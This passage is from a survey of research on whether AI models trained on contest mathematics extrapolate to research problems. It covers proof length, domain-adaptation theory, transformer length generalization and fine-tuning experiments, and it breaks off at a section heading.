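If new mathematics follows the same pattern, each level of definitions that a proof does without doubles its length. Skipping one or two new levels matters little, since the proof becomes at most four times as long. Skipping a theory with 30 new levels would make it about a billion times as long, so a solver would realistically have to build the theory. This would explain why contestants can usually manage with the definitions in the syllabus, while some research problems can't be solved until someone develops a new theory.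 However, Mathlib's levels are only a rough guide to how ideas build on one another.

### Finding the right definition

A solver may know that some definition would shorten a proof without knowing which one to introduce. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) presents an algorithm that finds lemmas. For one family of statements, the shortest cut-free proofs, which use no lemmas, have more than 2ⁿ steps. The algorithm turns them into proofs whose length grows in proportion to n. But it needs the long proof as input, so it cannot help when that proof is too long to write.

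Automated provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic, can discover some lemmas during their search, but *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* describes their methods as generally far too weak. Aksenov and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent could propose new definitions efficiently enough to guide its exploration.

A short proof can be harder to find than a long one. The long proof goes from 0 to 2⁴⁰ one number at a time, which requires no judgement, but the short proof requires the solver to think of safe jumps. A solver who would think of them only once in ten trillion attempts would be better off writing out the long proof.

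Definitions can also make a proof easier to find without making it shorter, so this benefit cannot be measured by proof length. Once someone has defined a safe jump, a natural question is whether two safe jumps make another, and the answer is the lemma that the proof needs. The many claims that Mathlib proofs use only once may help in a similar way, by giving the author intermediate goals to prove separately.

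AI systems state plenty of intermediate claims, but they seem worse than people at choosing ones that save work. Aryal compared proofs from 96 of OpenAI's projects with those from Mathlib and two human research efforts. The table shows how many proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, and how much of the available saving from naming repeated parts the proofs achieved.

| Source of the proofs | Proofs that their claims make longer | Share of available saving achieved | Same share, proofs without automated tactics |
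|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI projects | 40% | 31% | 55% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because automated tactics generate repetitive steps that no author could name. Asher and Pellegrino found more mixed evidence on reuse. In two of the four AI-generated libraries they studied, at least half of the text belongs to definitions and results that the rest of the library uses exactly once, compared with about a third in Mathlib. The other two are close to the human-written libraries.

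Some of the gap may arise because Mathlib's contributors revise it so that others can build on it, while OpenAI's projects aim at particular results. Asher and Pellegrino found that Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, about as many as one of the AI-generated libraries and four times as many as Mathlib itself. But the human research projects in Aryal's comparison also aimed at particular results, and they were much closer to Mathlib than OpenAI's were.

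## What theories of extrapolation cover

The three accounts of difficulty imply different demands on a system trained only on easy problems. If research proofs are just longer, the system must take more of the same kinds of steps. If they draw on more knowledge, it must work with unfamiliar terms or combine familiar ones in new ways. If they need new definitions or ideas, it must produce something absent from its training examples. Theorists have proved results about longer tasks and new combinations, mostly for toy tasks far simpler than any contest problem. The assumptions behind these results show what would have to be true of research mathematics for contest training to carry over.

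### Rare inputs and inputs that never occur

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. In the earlier example of a system that learns addition from numbers of up to ten digits, the support contains every pair of such numbers but no thirty-digit ones.

Sometimes a test differs from training only in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a solver fails on 2 per cent of geometry problems and 20 per cent of combinatorics problems. The same solver will fail on 3.8 per cent of a collection that is nine-tenths geometry and one-tenth combinatorics, and on 11 per cent of an even mixture. Anyone who knows the two failure rates can predict the new total. A developer can also give combinatorics problems more weight in training. In lecture slides on machine learning, Mohri calls this setting sample bias correction, and assumes that the same rule determines the correct answers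 in training and in the test.

Weighting can't help with inputs outside the support, because there are no training examples there to weight. For real collections of problems, deciding what the support includes takes judgement, because olympiad setters don't draw problems at random from a fixed list. A question about Gorenstein rings could not appear at an olympiad, but Erdős problem 397 appeared in a selection test for one.

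### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that applies to both kinds of shift. It concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof is valid. Imagine an automatic grader that learned from labelled olympiad proofs, the source, and now judges research proofs, the target. Then

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

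where d is the HΔH-divergence between the two distributions of proofs, and λ is the combined error of the best single predictor on both. The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error is how often the grader misjudges olympiad proofs, and it is easy to measure.

The divergence d depends on H, the set of predictors that training could produce. Any two predictors in H disagree at some rate on olympiad proofs and at some rate on research proofs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d. The divergence is small if predictors that agree on olympiad proofs must also agree on most research proofs.

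λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two kinds of proof that any single predictor in H achieves. It is large if no predictor in H does well on both, for example if olympiad graders want every step written out while research referees accept a citation.

If the source error is 0.05, ½d is 0.20 and λ is 0.05, their sum is 0.30, so the grader misjudges at most 30 per cent of research proofs. If ½d rises to 0.60, the limit rises to 70 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin. Once the sum reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1.

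For modern AI systems, the bound probably guarantees little or nothing. A large network can represent so many predictors that some pair will agree on every olympiad proof and disagree on nearly every research proof. For example, the two might differ only on proofs that mention a term from graduate algebra. Then ½d is close to 1. The grader could still succeed, but its success would depend on something the bound leaves out, such as a tendency of the training method to favour some predictors over others.

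Measuring λ is also a problem because it requires correct labels for research proofs, the expensive labels that developers hoped to avoid. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why they can't ignore λ, with an example like the following. Place 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points alternately along a line. The right answer is "no" for every source point and "yes" for every target point. Each predictor in H outputs "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. Any stretch of the line holds almost equally many points of each kind, so ½d is about 0.001. But λ is about 1, and a predictor that fits the source outputs "no" almost everywhere and gets nearly every target point wrong.

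### Two rules that fit the same data

The same work contains a more general argument for pessimism, which applies when every target input lies outside the training support. Two rules can both fit the training data, agreeing on all training inputs, and give opposite answers everywhere else. The learner gets the same data whichever rule is correct, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction on a target input matches exactly one of the rules, so the learner's error rates under the two rules add up to 1 and average one half across the two rules. More training data, a better learner or a collection of unlabelled research problems would not change this.

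One natural remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target, such as the hardest olympiad problems. Ben-David and colleagues describe two situations that a learner cannot tell apart, because the labelled and unlabelled data are the same in both. Weighting the examples this way cuts the target error from about 100 per cent to about zero in one situation and raises it from about zero to about 100 per cent in the other.

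The two rules are equally plausible in this argument, but in mathematics they rarely are. Someone who has learned to carry digits in ten-digit sums has good reason to reject a rule that changes every answer from the eleventh digit on, because that rule is needlessly complicated even though it fits the data. Extrapolation is therefore possible, but it always requires a preference for some rules over others that does not come from the training data. Whether a learner extrapolates correctly depends on whether it prefers the right rules.

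### When short examples teach a rule for long inputs

Researchers know most about this preference for input length. A system shows length generalization if it handles inputs longer than any in its training data. Most of the theory is about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every token can draw on information from earlier tokens. It usually has a position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text.

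In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. One short rule works at any length: write the next number, and stop after reaching the endpoint. The endpoints in training ranged up to 155, so the numbers in the longer sequences had already appeared in training and only the length was new.

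Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise in this way if a single transformer can solve the task at every length and the solution is a short program in RASP-L. RASP-L is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and it has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They also require the training data to be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fit it but fail on other inputs. For example, if every training sequence ended at 50, a program that stops at 50 would also fit the data.

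The conjecture also accounts for well-known failures. Transformers struggle to add numbers longer than those in training, and to decide whether a long string contains an even number of a's, a task called parity. Zhou and colleagues could not write simple RASP-L programs for these tasks in their usual form. When they changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps so that such programs existed, the models generalised. However, the 2024 paper *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* argues that a short program need not be easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights may mix many computations together.

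Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. It picks nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalises extra layers, large weights, high precision and attention between distant positions. If one fixed algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positions only through regularly repeating patterns and relations between nearby tokens, then from some n onwards the chosen transformers give the right output on every input up to length n.

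The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite input length. Once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a formal language for programs that count and compare. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, but none can compute parity, add numbers of any length or copy arbitrary text. They trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given language has a C-RASP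 program, as long as a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise that language. Its experiments agree with the predictions.

The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute this length in general, even for two-layer transformers and with a limit on the size of the program to be learned. Such an algorithm would also decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, which Matiyasevich had shown no algorithm can do. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, training strings of exponential length are enough, and in the worst case the learner needs at least one string that long.

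For any fixed k, C-RASP has a program for parity on strings with at most k a's, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed. Yet they fail even when k is only 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a bound on the number of training examples that grows exponentially with k. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, the bound grows only polynomially.

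Conversely, a model can do well over a limited range on a task that has no program for all lengths. Yang and colleagues cite addition experiments in which models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could generalise to 60. If proofs behave similarly, contest solutions may be too short to learn from, and a larger model would not make up for that.

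A long proof fits this theory only if one short rule governs every step. Checking a formal proof comes close because the rules of inference are the same on line 10,000 as on line 10. Finding a proof is different because the solver must choose the steps, and nobody knows a short rule for choosing them well.

### Writing out the steps

Current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets a network with a fixed number of layers compute for longer. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that this helps less with longer problems than earlier work had suggested. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, length generalization can be guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Researchers believe that this class excludes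 evaluating long logical formulas and tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

One obstacle is looking up a value that has changed. A solver that keeps updating the value of x needs the value next to the last occurrence of x. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), a C-RASP program can retrieve information next to the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, but not next to the last.

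Kraus and colleagues get round this by giving every memory location its own label and recording each change of value. If the supply of labels grows with the problem, an idealised learner can learn from short examples to carry out any computation at any length. In their experiments, both techniques also helped real models with long inputs. Mathematicians do something similar when they number their lemmas, so a well-organised long proof may be easier for a model to handle than its length suggests.

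*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the network so that it repeats the same layers as many times as a problem requires. This suits parity and addition, which can be solved by repeating one short step. The looped networks generalised to longer inputs better than the baseline methods.

### Familiar skills in new combinations

A problem can also be new because it combines familiar skills in an unfamiliar way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates this kind of novelty from length by testing new patterns in arithmetic puzzles no larger than those in training. *OMEGA* (2025) adds that such a problem should require fusing two skills, not just using one after the other.

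*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a small example. The task has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. The first step produces z, which is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 1 if they differ. The second step compares z with x₃ in the same way to give the answer. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110.

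A network that has learned the two steps can handle both 100 and 110. Input 100 gives z = 1 and x₃ = 0, the same pair as training input 010. Input 110 gives z = 0 and x₃ = 0, the same pair as 000. But the network must represent each value of z in only one way. If it stores the result of comparing 1 with 0 differently from the result of comparing 0 with 1, the 1-with-0 result appears in training only with x₃ = 1, in input 101, and the second step may fail on 100.

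Li proves that a network that is right on its training data will also handle new combinations if its parts match the real parts of the task, each part represents its results without ambiguity or duplication, and every input that a part receives in the test occurred in training. Li also argues that these conditions are necessary for a guarantee, but assumes the one about inputs instead of deriving it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives a related guarantee, which needs fewer examples if the practice inputs for each skill resemble its inputs in the combined task.

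Some research problems probably meet Li's conditions, such as an open question that can be solved with two standard techniques, each applied to objects of a familiar type. Furstenberg's proof of Szemerédi's theorem fits them less easily. Mathematicians already knew ergodic theory and sets of whole numbers, but Furstenberg had to find a new way to turn such a set into a dynamical system. Li's theorem would cover his proof only if that step had also appeared in training.

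### Reading a definition and inventing one

The impossibility argument doesn't rule out solving a problem with an unfamiliar term if the problem defines that term. Without a definition, a system that has never met "fragrant" sets can't know which sets the word describes, because two opposite rules for using it would fit all the training data equally well. The definition makes only one of those rules correct. The solver can then replace the term with its definition, as in the unfolding of terms described earlier, and continue with words it knows. Mathematical writing constantly requires applying definitions, and a system can learn to do this from other definitions.

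Kraus and colleagues use an extension of C-RASP whose programs can check whether two unfamiliar symbols match. For an idealised learner, this extends the guarantee of length generalization to symbols absent from training. Applying a definition starts with such a match, between the term in the problem and the term being defined. It also requires understanding how the concept behaves, which may partly explain why provers did worse with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's in TaoBench.

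A solver who must invent a definition has no existing text to match, just as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't mention Kummer's ideal numbers. The theorems about length require a fixed rule that short examples already reveal, and Li's theorem requires a way to divide the task into parts that occurred in training. Finding such parts was Kummer's main difficulty. These theorems therefore don't cover invention, but they also don't show that a trained system is incapable of it.

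### Is research mathematics out of range at all?

So far we have assumed that a system trains only on easy problems. But language models train on text that includes research papers, so research mathematics may not require them to extrapolate.

The theory gives this objection some support. Ben-David and colleagues (2009) also consider a learner that gives a share α of the weight to labelled target examples and the rest to source examples. The learner's weighted error differs from its target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 0.9, this gap is at most 0.45 when half the weight is on target examples and 0.09 when nine-tenths is. The impossibility argument also assumes that the learner has no labelled target examples.

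Published papers, however, are imperfect examples of the target. They present problems that someone solved, while many of today's well-studied open problems are open because the methods in those papers have failed on them. Papers also leave out the failed attempts, as Liu points out. But they contain many definitions, along with the problems that prompted them. A system might learn from these how mathematicians arrive at useful concepts, and invention would then be a skill with its own training examples. The theorems neither support nor exclude this possibility, because nobody has identified a rule that leads from one such invention to the next.

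The objection does show that not all research mathematics is out of range. Erdős problem 728 was open, but it was solved with known methods, so it was probably in range for a system that had learned them. Another open problem may need a step unlike anything in the training data.

Models also search and adapt while they work on a problem, which gives them information that the impossibility argument leaves out. A proof that Lean accepts is in effect a labelled target example. If only two opposite rules are possible, one checked answer shows which is right. But if the answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions are unrelated, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and each checked answer settles only one question. Feedback therefore helps most when problems have a lot in common.

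Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study a one-layer transformer that tracks how a series of operations changes a state. For some operations, a model trained on short series can handle much longer ones. For rearrangements of several objects, it can handle only a fixed multiple of the training length. If it then trains on its own solutions, each round doubles the length it can handle, so ten rounds multiply it by about 1,000, up to a maximum that depends on the model. This is consistent with the limit that Kraus and colleagues found, which concerns unlimited lengths and a fixed vocabulary. The rule for a single step stays the same, so the model learns to solve longer problems without learning a new concept.

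Search could in principle produce new concepts. A program that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually reach any proof that exists, along with whatever definitions it uses, but these theorems place no useful limit on the computation this would take. A solver can use Lean to check a finished lemma, but not to judge whether a half-developed definition is worth pursuing.

The table lists what would have to hold for training on easier problems to carry over to each kind of difficulty.

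| What makes the problem hard | Assumption needed | Theoretical support |
|---|---|---|
| A topic that is rare in training | The topic lies within the training support, and the same rule gives the answers | Good: reweighting corrects for the difference in frequency |
| A longer proof made of the same kinds of steps | One short rule works at every length, with suitable position encoding and long enough training examples | Proved for an idealised learner, but with no general way to compute the training length needed |
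| A long chain in which values keep changing | The solver labels intermediate results and records every change | Proved for an idealised learner with a growing supply of labels |
| Many choices between familiar moves | The choices resemble those in training, and one predictor does well on both | The domain adaptation bound, which is probably empty for large networks |
| A given definition never met before | Applying definitions is a learned skill | Partial: guarantees cover matching new symbols, but not understanding a concept |
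| A new combination of known ideas | The system divides the problem correctly, and training covered every input to each part | Proved under these conditions |
| A new connection or a new definition | The system favours useful concepts over the many others it could form | None: search may succeed, but without a useful limit on its cost |

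## Experiments that train on easier problems and test on harder ones

A model's score on hard problems does not show whether it extrapolates from easier ones unless its training data are known, and developers rarely publish those data. Some researchers therefore run controlled experiments in which they train an existing language model further on problems of one kind or level, then test it on harder ones. This controls only the last stage of training. Pretraining, the first stage, may already have included much harder mathematics. If training on easy problems improves results on hard ones, it may have taught the model a skill that carries over or brought out one it already had.

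The extra training is usually either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### The optimism of 2024 and what changed it

Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven measures of difficulty, six of them human measures such as school grade. They found that models trained on easy questions often did well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. Since hard questions are expensive to label and their labels contain more errors, the researchers concluded that collecting easy ones can be better.

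*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy problems, then used it on harder problems to choose among a model's solutions or to reward them in reinforcement learning. The hope was that skill at judging solutions carries over to harder problems better than skill at writing them.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* tested the claim about easy training data on a finer difficulty scale. The researchers estimated how hard each question was from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset, then sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

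The gains were largest on neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, training on the easiest group helped with nearby groups, but the benefit disappeared from about the sixth group upwards. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Qwen models improved moderately across groups, while the Llama models mostly did not improve.

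The study's difficulty estimates hardly matched human measures, which could explain the earlier optimism. A model that seemed to have moved up a level may have been tested on questions about as hard as before. Earlier studies also used only two or three levels, which made it hard to tell a small step from a large one.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while the later study compared each trained model with the same model before training. If neither kind of training improves a model much, easy training will match hard training and still produce little or no gain.

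The groups were also small. MATH, a set of competition problems, had 1,324 questions, or about 132 per group, and the models had already had far more training than that. The weak transfer may therefore mean that the models learned little from any group. Faulty answer keys could also contribute by placing easy questions in the hardest groups.

### Larger problems, combined skills and new methods

Sorting problems by difficulty does not show why some are harder. *OMEGA* varies what makes the test problems harder, using three kinds of test adapted from Boden's categories of creativity. The problems come from 40 templates and require about as much knowledge as AIME problems. In each experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above their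 average.

Exploratory tests use larger versions of the practice problems. One family consists of logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and, for example, whose birthday falls in which month. The model practised on puzzles with up to three people and three attributes and was tested on puzzles with up to four. Its accuracy started at about 30 per cent and rose by 61 percentage points on new puzzles of the practised sizes and by 53 on the larger ones.

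Other families showed less transfer. In geometry, the gains were 31 points at the practised levels and 8 points one level up. In finding greatest common divisors, practice on the two lowest levels raised accuracy on the third only from 6 to 10 per cent. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3 per cent, even after practice on the first four.

Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. In one pair, the model learned to count the regions formed when a polygon's diagonals are overlaid with a rotated copy of themselves, and to calculate how often a pattern of letters should appear in a random word. The test problem was to count the rectangles whose sides all lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. Accuracy rose by nearly 70 points from 13 per cent on the rotation problems, and from 6 to 22 per cent on the letter patterns. On combined problems,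 accuracy improved little or not at all for most pairs of skills, but rose by 7.5 and 15 points for the two best pairs.

Transformative tests use problems that resemble the training problems but need a different method. In one case, the model trained on finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows, by eliminating entries one at a time. The test uses a matrix of size n with 1s and 0s in a chequerboard pattern. Its rows alternate between two patterns, so its rank is 2 however large n is. Training raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the test from 70 to 40 per cent. In most other problem families, accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one family, but only because the old method still worked on some simple variants.

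Success extends most easily to longer versions of a task and least easily to new methods, which agrees with what the theory covers. But the experiment is weaker evidence for this order than it first appears. The compositional and transformative tests had only 20 to 50 problems each, so a change of 30 points could come from as few as six problems. The model also still failed on the letter patterns 78 per cent of the time, so its failure on the rectangles does not show that it was unable to combine two skills it had mastered.

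*OMEGA* puts the rectangle problem in two categories. It uses the problem as a compositional test after practice on rotations and letter patterns, but also gives it as an example of an exploratory test after practice on counting rectangles in an octagon. Whether the problem requires a new combination of skills or just a larger calculation therefore depends on what the solver has practised, which is unknown for most models tested on research problems.

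GRPO itself may explain part of the failure on new methods. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 96 per cent of the time. If success depends on a move that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.6 per cent of groups contain a success, and the rest give training no successful solution to favour. This kind of reinforcement learning can make a rare method common, but it can seldom reinforce a method that the model almost never tries.

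Accumulated mistakes do not fully explain why models fail on larger problems of the same kind. The researchers had an AI model classify the steps in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems. Calculation made up about 65 per cent of the text at the lowest difficulty level but less than 40 per cent at the seventh, where guesses about the answer had replaced it. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the higher levels. DeepSeek-R1 increasingly gave up on the routine method as the problems grew, which would not follow from a constant error rate per step.

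### Moving up within a single contest

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects models' performance on the 2024 AIME. They sorted the contest's 30 problems into four tiers by how well several models solved them. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved the 4 Easy problems more than half the time. Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 solutions also solved the 10 Medium problems more than half the time. The next 12 problems were Hard, and the last 4, on which the models' accuracy was below 10 per cent, were Extremely Hard.

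The training data were DeepSeek-R1's solutions to other mathematics problems, excluding those that reached a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts. The last row shows results for OpenThinker2, a public model that other developers built from the same starting model.

| Solutions used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
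| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |

The topic of the training problems hardly affected the jump on Medium problems. Models trained only on algebra and models trained only on geometry both solved about 91 per cent of the Medium problems. Training on short solutions, or on solutions by a Gemini model, worked less well. The models therefore seem to have learned to make long attempts with frequent checks, and to have applied this method to mathematics they already knew. Topic may matter more in research, since Liu considers it unclear whether ability in one area transfers to another.

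The main obstacle on Hard problems was reliability over many steps. Sun and colleagues divided one geometry problem into four parts and gave them separately to LIMO, a model fine-tuned on about 800 solutions. It solved the parts in 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 per cent of attempts. If errors were independent, it would solve the whole problem in 19 per cent of attempts. It did so in one of eight, or 12.5 per cent. More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. Choosing training problems that resembled the Hard ones helped less than doubling the number of problems.

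More data made no difference on the Extremely Hard problems, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a need for unconventional strategies. One of these problems is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to consider each possible number of blue corners in turn, but DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to a more complicated way of counting. Yet it could solve the case of exactly four blue corners when asked about that alone. It struggled partly with organising a long solution, as well as with finding an idea.

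The zeros in the last column are also partly due to how the researchers chose the tier, which contains the problems that similar models had already failed. With four problems and eight attempts at each, a model with a 9 per cent chance of success per attempt would still score zero about one time in twenty. STILL-3, a model that can run Python programs, got 25 per cent, so computation may sometimes replace the missing insight. Sun and colleagues did not restrict the training data to problems easier than AIME, so their results show the effect of more contest practice, which is a more favourable test than training on easy problems alone.

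### Reinforcement learning on easier problems in 2026

If a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, a mixture of levels should work better than hard problems alone. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found this on synthetic tasks in which values depend on one another. When the training set included simple examples, the model solved harder instances than any it had trained on. It failed completely on the hard instances when it trained without simple examples, and it also failed when it trained only on very simple ones.

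This may help to explain a conflicting result by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), which *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* summarises. They found that reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest examples and gained little from easy ones. The model may still have been able to solve their hardest examples in some of its attempts.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its method, EasyRL, starts from easy labelled problems that make up 10 per cent of the data and then improves the model over several rounds. The reported gains on mathematical reasoning were 7.7 and 12.1 per cent for two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, but 3.5 per cent for a Llama model. The two families differed similarly on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues point out that Qwen models already tend to check their work and backtrack before any such training, while Llama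 models do not. Training on easy problems may therefore have strengthened existing habits more than it created new ones.

Models can find it harder to transfer a procedure to a new representation than to more complex tasks in the same one. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 low-complexity tasks. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on more complex tasks in the same representation, and GRPO helped most. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, such as ordinary language instead of code, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Research problems often present a familiar procedure in unfamiliar terms, so training on longer versions of contest problems would not necessarily prepare a model for them.

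None of these experiments tests that directly, because their hard problems are synthetic or come from contests and examinations. The same is true of much other work on reinforcement learning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains on about 40,000 contest problems and tests on four collections that it classes as competition mathematics. All seven test sets in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) consist of contest-style problems. As late as November 2026, *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) used the step from GSM8K to AIME as its main test of extrapolation. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) had models find inputs that produce a given output for 24 functions defined in the prompt. These designs make clear what "harder" means, but success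 on them shows at most that a model can handle the lower part of the ladder.

### Learning from failed attempts at research problems

*ResearchMath-14K* comes closer to research and reverses the usual plan of training on easy problems with reliable answers. Two language models wrote 220,000 attempts at its research questions, most of which have no known answer. Two stronger models then judged a sample of 1,000 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 3.7 per cent as correct, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 4.3 per cent.

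The researchers nevertheless fine-tuned three small models on about 77,000 of the attempts. For comparison, they trained the same models on two existing datasets, Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 and DASD, which consist mainly of contest-style problems or problems with checkable answers. One judge rated 92 per cent of the Nemotron solutions correct, and the other rated 78 per cent correct. All three training sets contained about the same amount of text. The table gives the average score on three collections of graduate and research problems: the Challenge part of SOOHAK, Humanity's Last Exam and ArxivMath.

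| Model | Before training | After Nemotron | After DASD | After *ResearchMath-14K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.86 | 5.03 | 4.43 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.82 | 6.95 | 7.77 | 10.55 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 6.02 | 6.22 | 7.54 | 8.55 |

On average, the failed research attempts added 2.1 points, DASD added 0.0, and Nemotron subtracted 0.5. On AIME and SOOHAK-Mini, DASD added the most at 9.5 points, followed by the research attempts at 6.9 and Nemotron at 0.8.

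A gain of two points is small, and scores on individual collections varied by up to three points between runs. But the research attempts gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations of model and research collection, which would be surprising if they made no difference. They also helped more than additional contest data did. Replacing half of a larger DASD training set with research attempts, with the total amount of text unchanged, raised the average score on all four types of test, including by 5.7 points on written proofs graded by an AI model.

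The researchers suggest that much of the gain comes from the content of the problems. Contest-style and research data each helped most with problems of the same kind. Training on research attempts exposes a model to specialised terms and standard techniques even when the attempts contain wrong arguments, so this explanation fits the view that research is hard because of the knowledge it requires.

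Diversity is another possible explanation. The researchers used text similarity to estimate how many distinct kinds of reasoning appeared in 2,000 solutions from each dataset. They found about 139 in the research attempts, 117 in DASD and 101 in Nemotron. The gains on research problems follow the same order, but three datasets are too few to establish a cause, and diversity does not explain why DASD did better on contest problems.

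The style of the attempts probably matters as well. The raw data included many responses that made no real attempt and citations of papers that do not exist, and an early model trained on unfiltered attempts produced degenerate text and hallucinations. The researchers then told the models writing the attempts to engage with each problem and state which steps remained unresolved, and they filtered out attempts that showed signs of giving up or inventing sources. In a trial on 500 questions, the new instructions cut the share of non-attempts from 22 per cent to zero. The comparison datasets came from different models with different instructions, so some of the gain may come from the style of the attempts. A fairer test would have the same model attempt contest and research problems under the same instructions.

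It is also unclear whether the wrong attempts helped. About 3,000 of the 77,000 attempts (4 per cent) were correct, and Sun and colleagues got a large improvement on AIME from just 1,000 correct solutions. Training one model on the correct attempts and another on an equal number of wrong ones would help settle this.

Training on DASD's solutions raised contest scores by 9.5 points but did not raise the average research score, which is discouraging for developers who hope to rely on easy problems with reliable labels. Olmo's research score rose by 1.5 points and Qwen's fell by about one. None of the three models had more than 7 billion parameters, and larger models might transfer more. The success of the unverified attempts suggests that developers can train on research problems before anyone can label them. They still need reliable answers to some research problems for testing, and the answers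 in this experiment came from collections that experts had written or that drew on published papers.

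## What scores at successive levels show

People draw opposite conclusions from the scores of the strongest AI systems on successive levels of mathematics, from school contests up to unpublished research. Some see a sudden drop between contests and research and infer that the two differ in kind. Others point out that AI systems mastered the levels in order within little more than a year, and infer that all the levels lie on a single scale of difficulty.

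### From contests to research problems with exact answers

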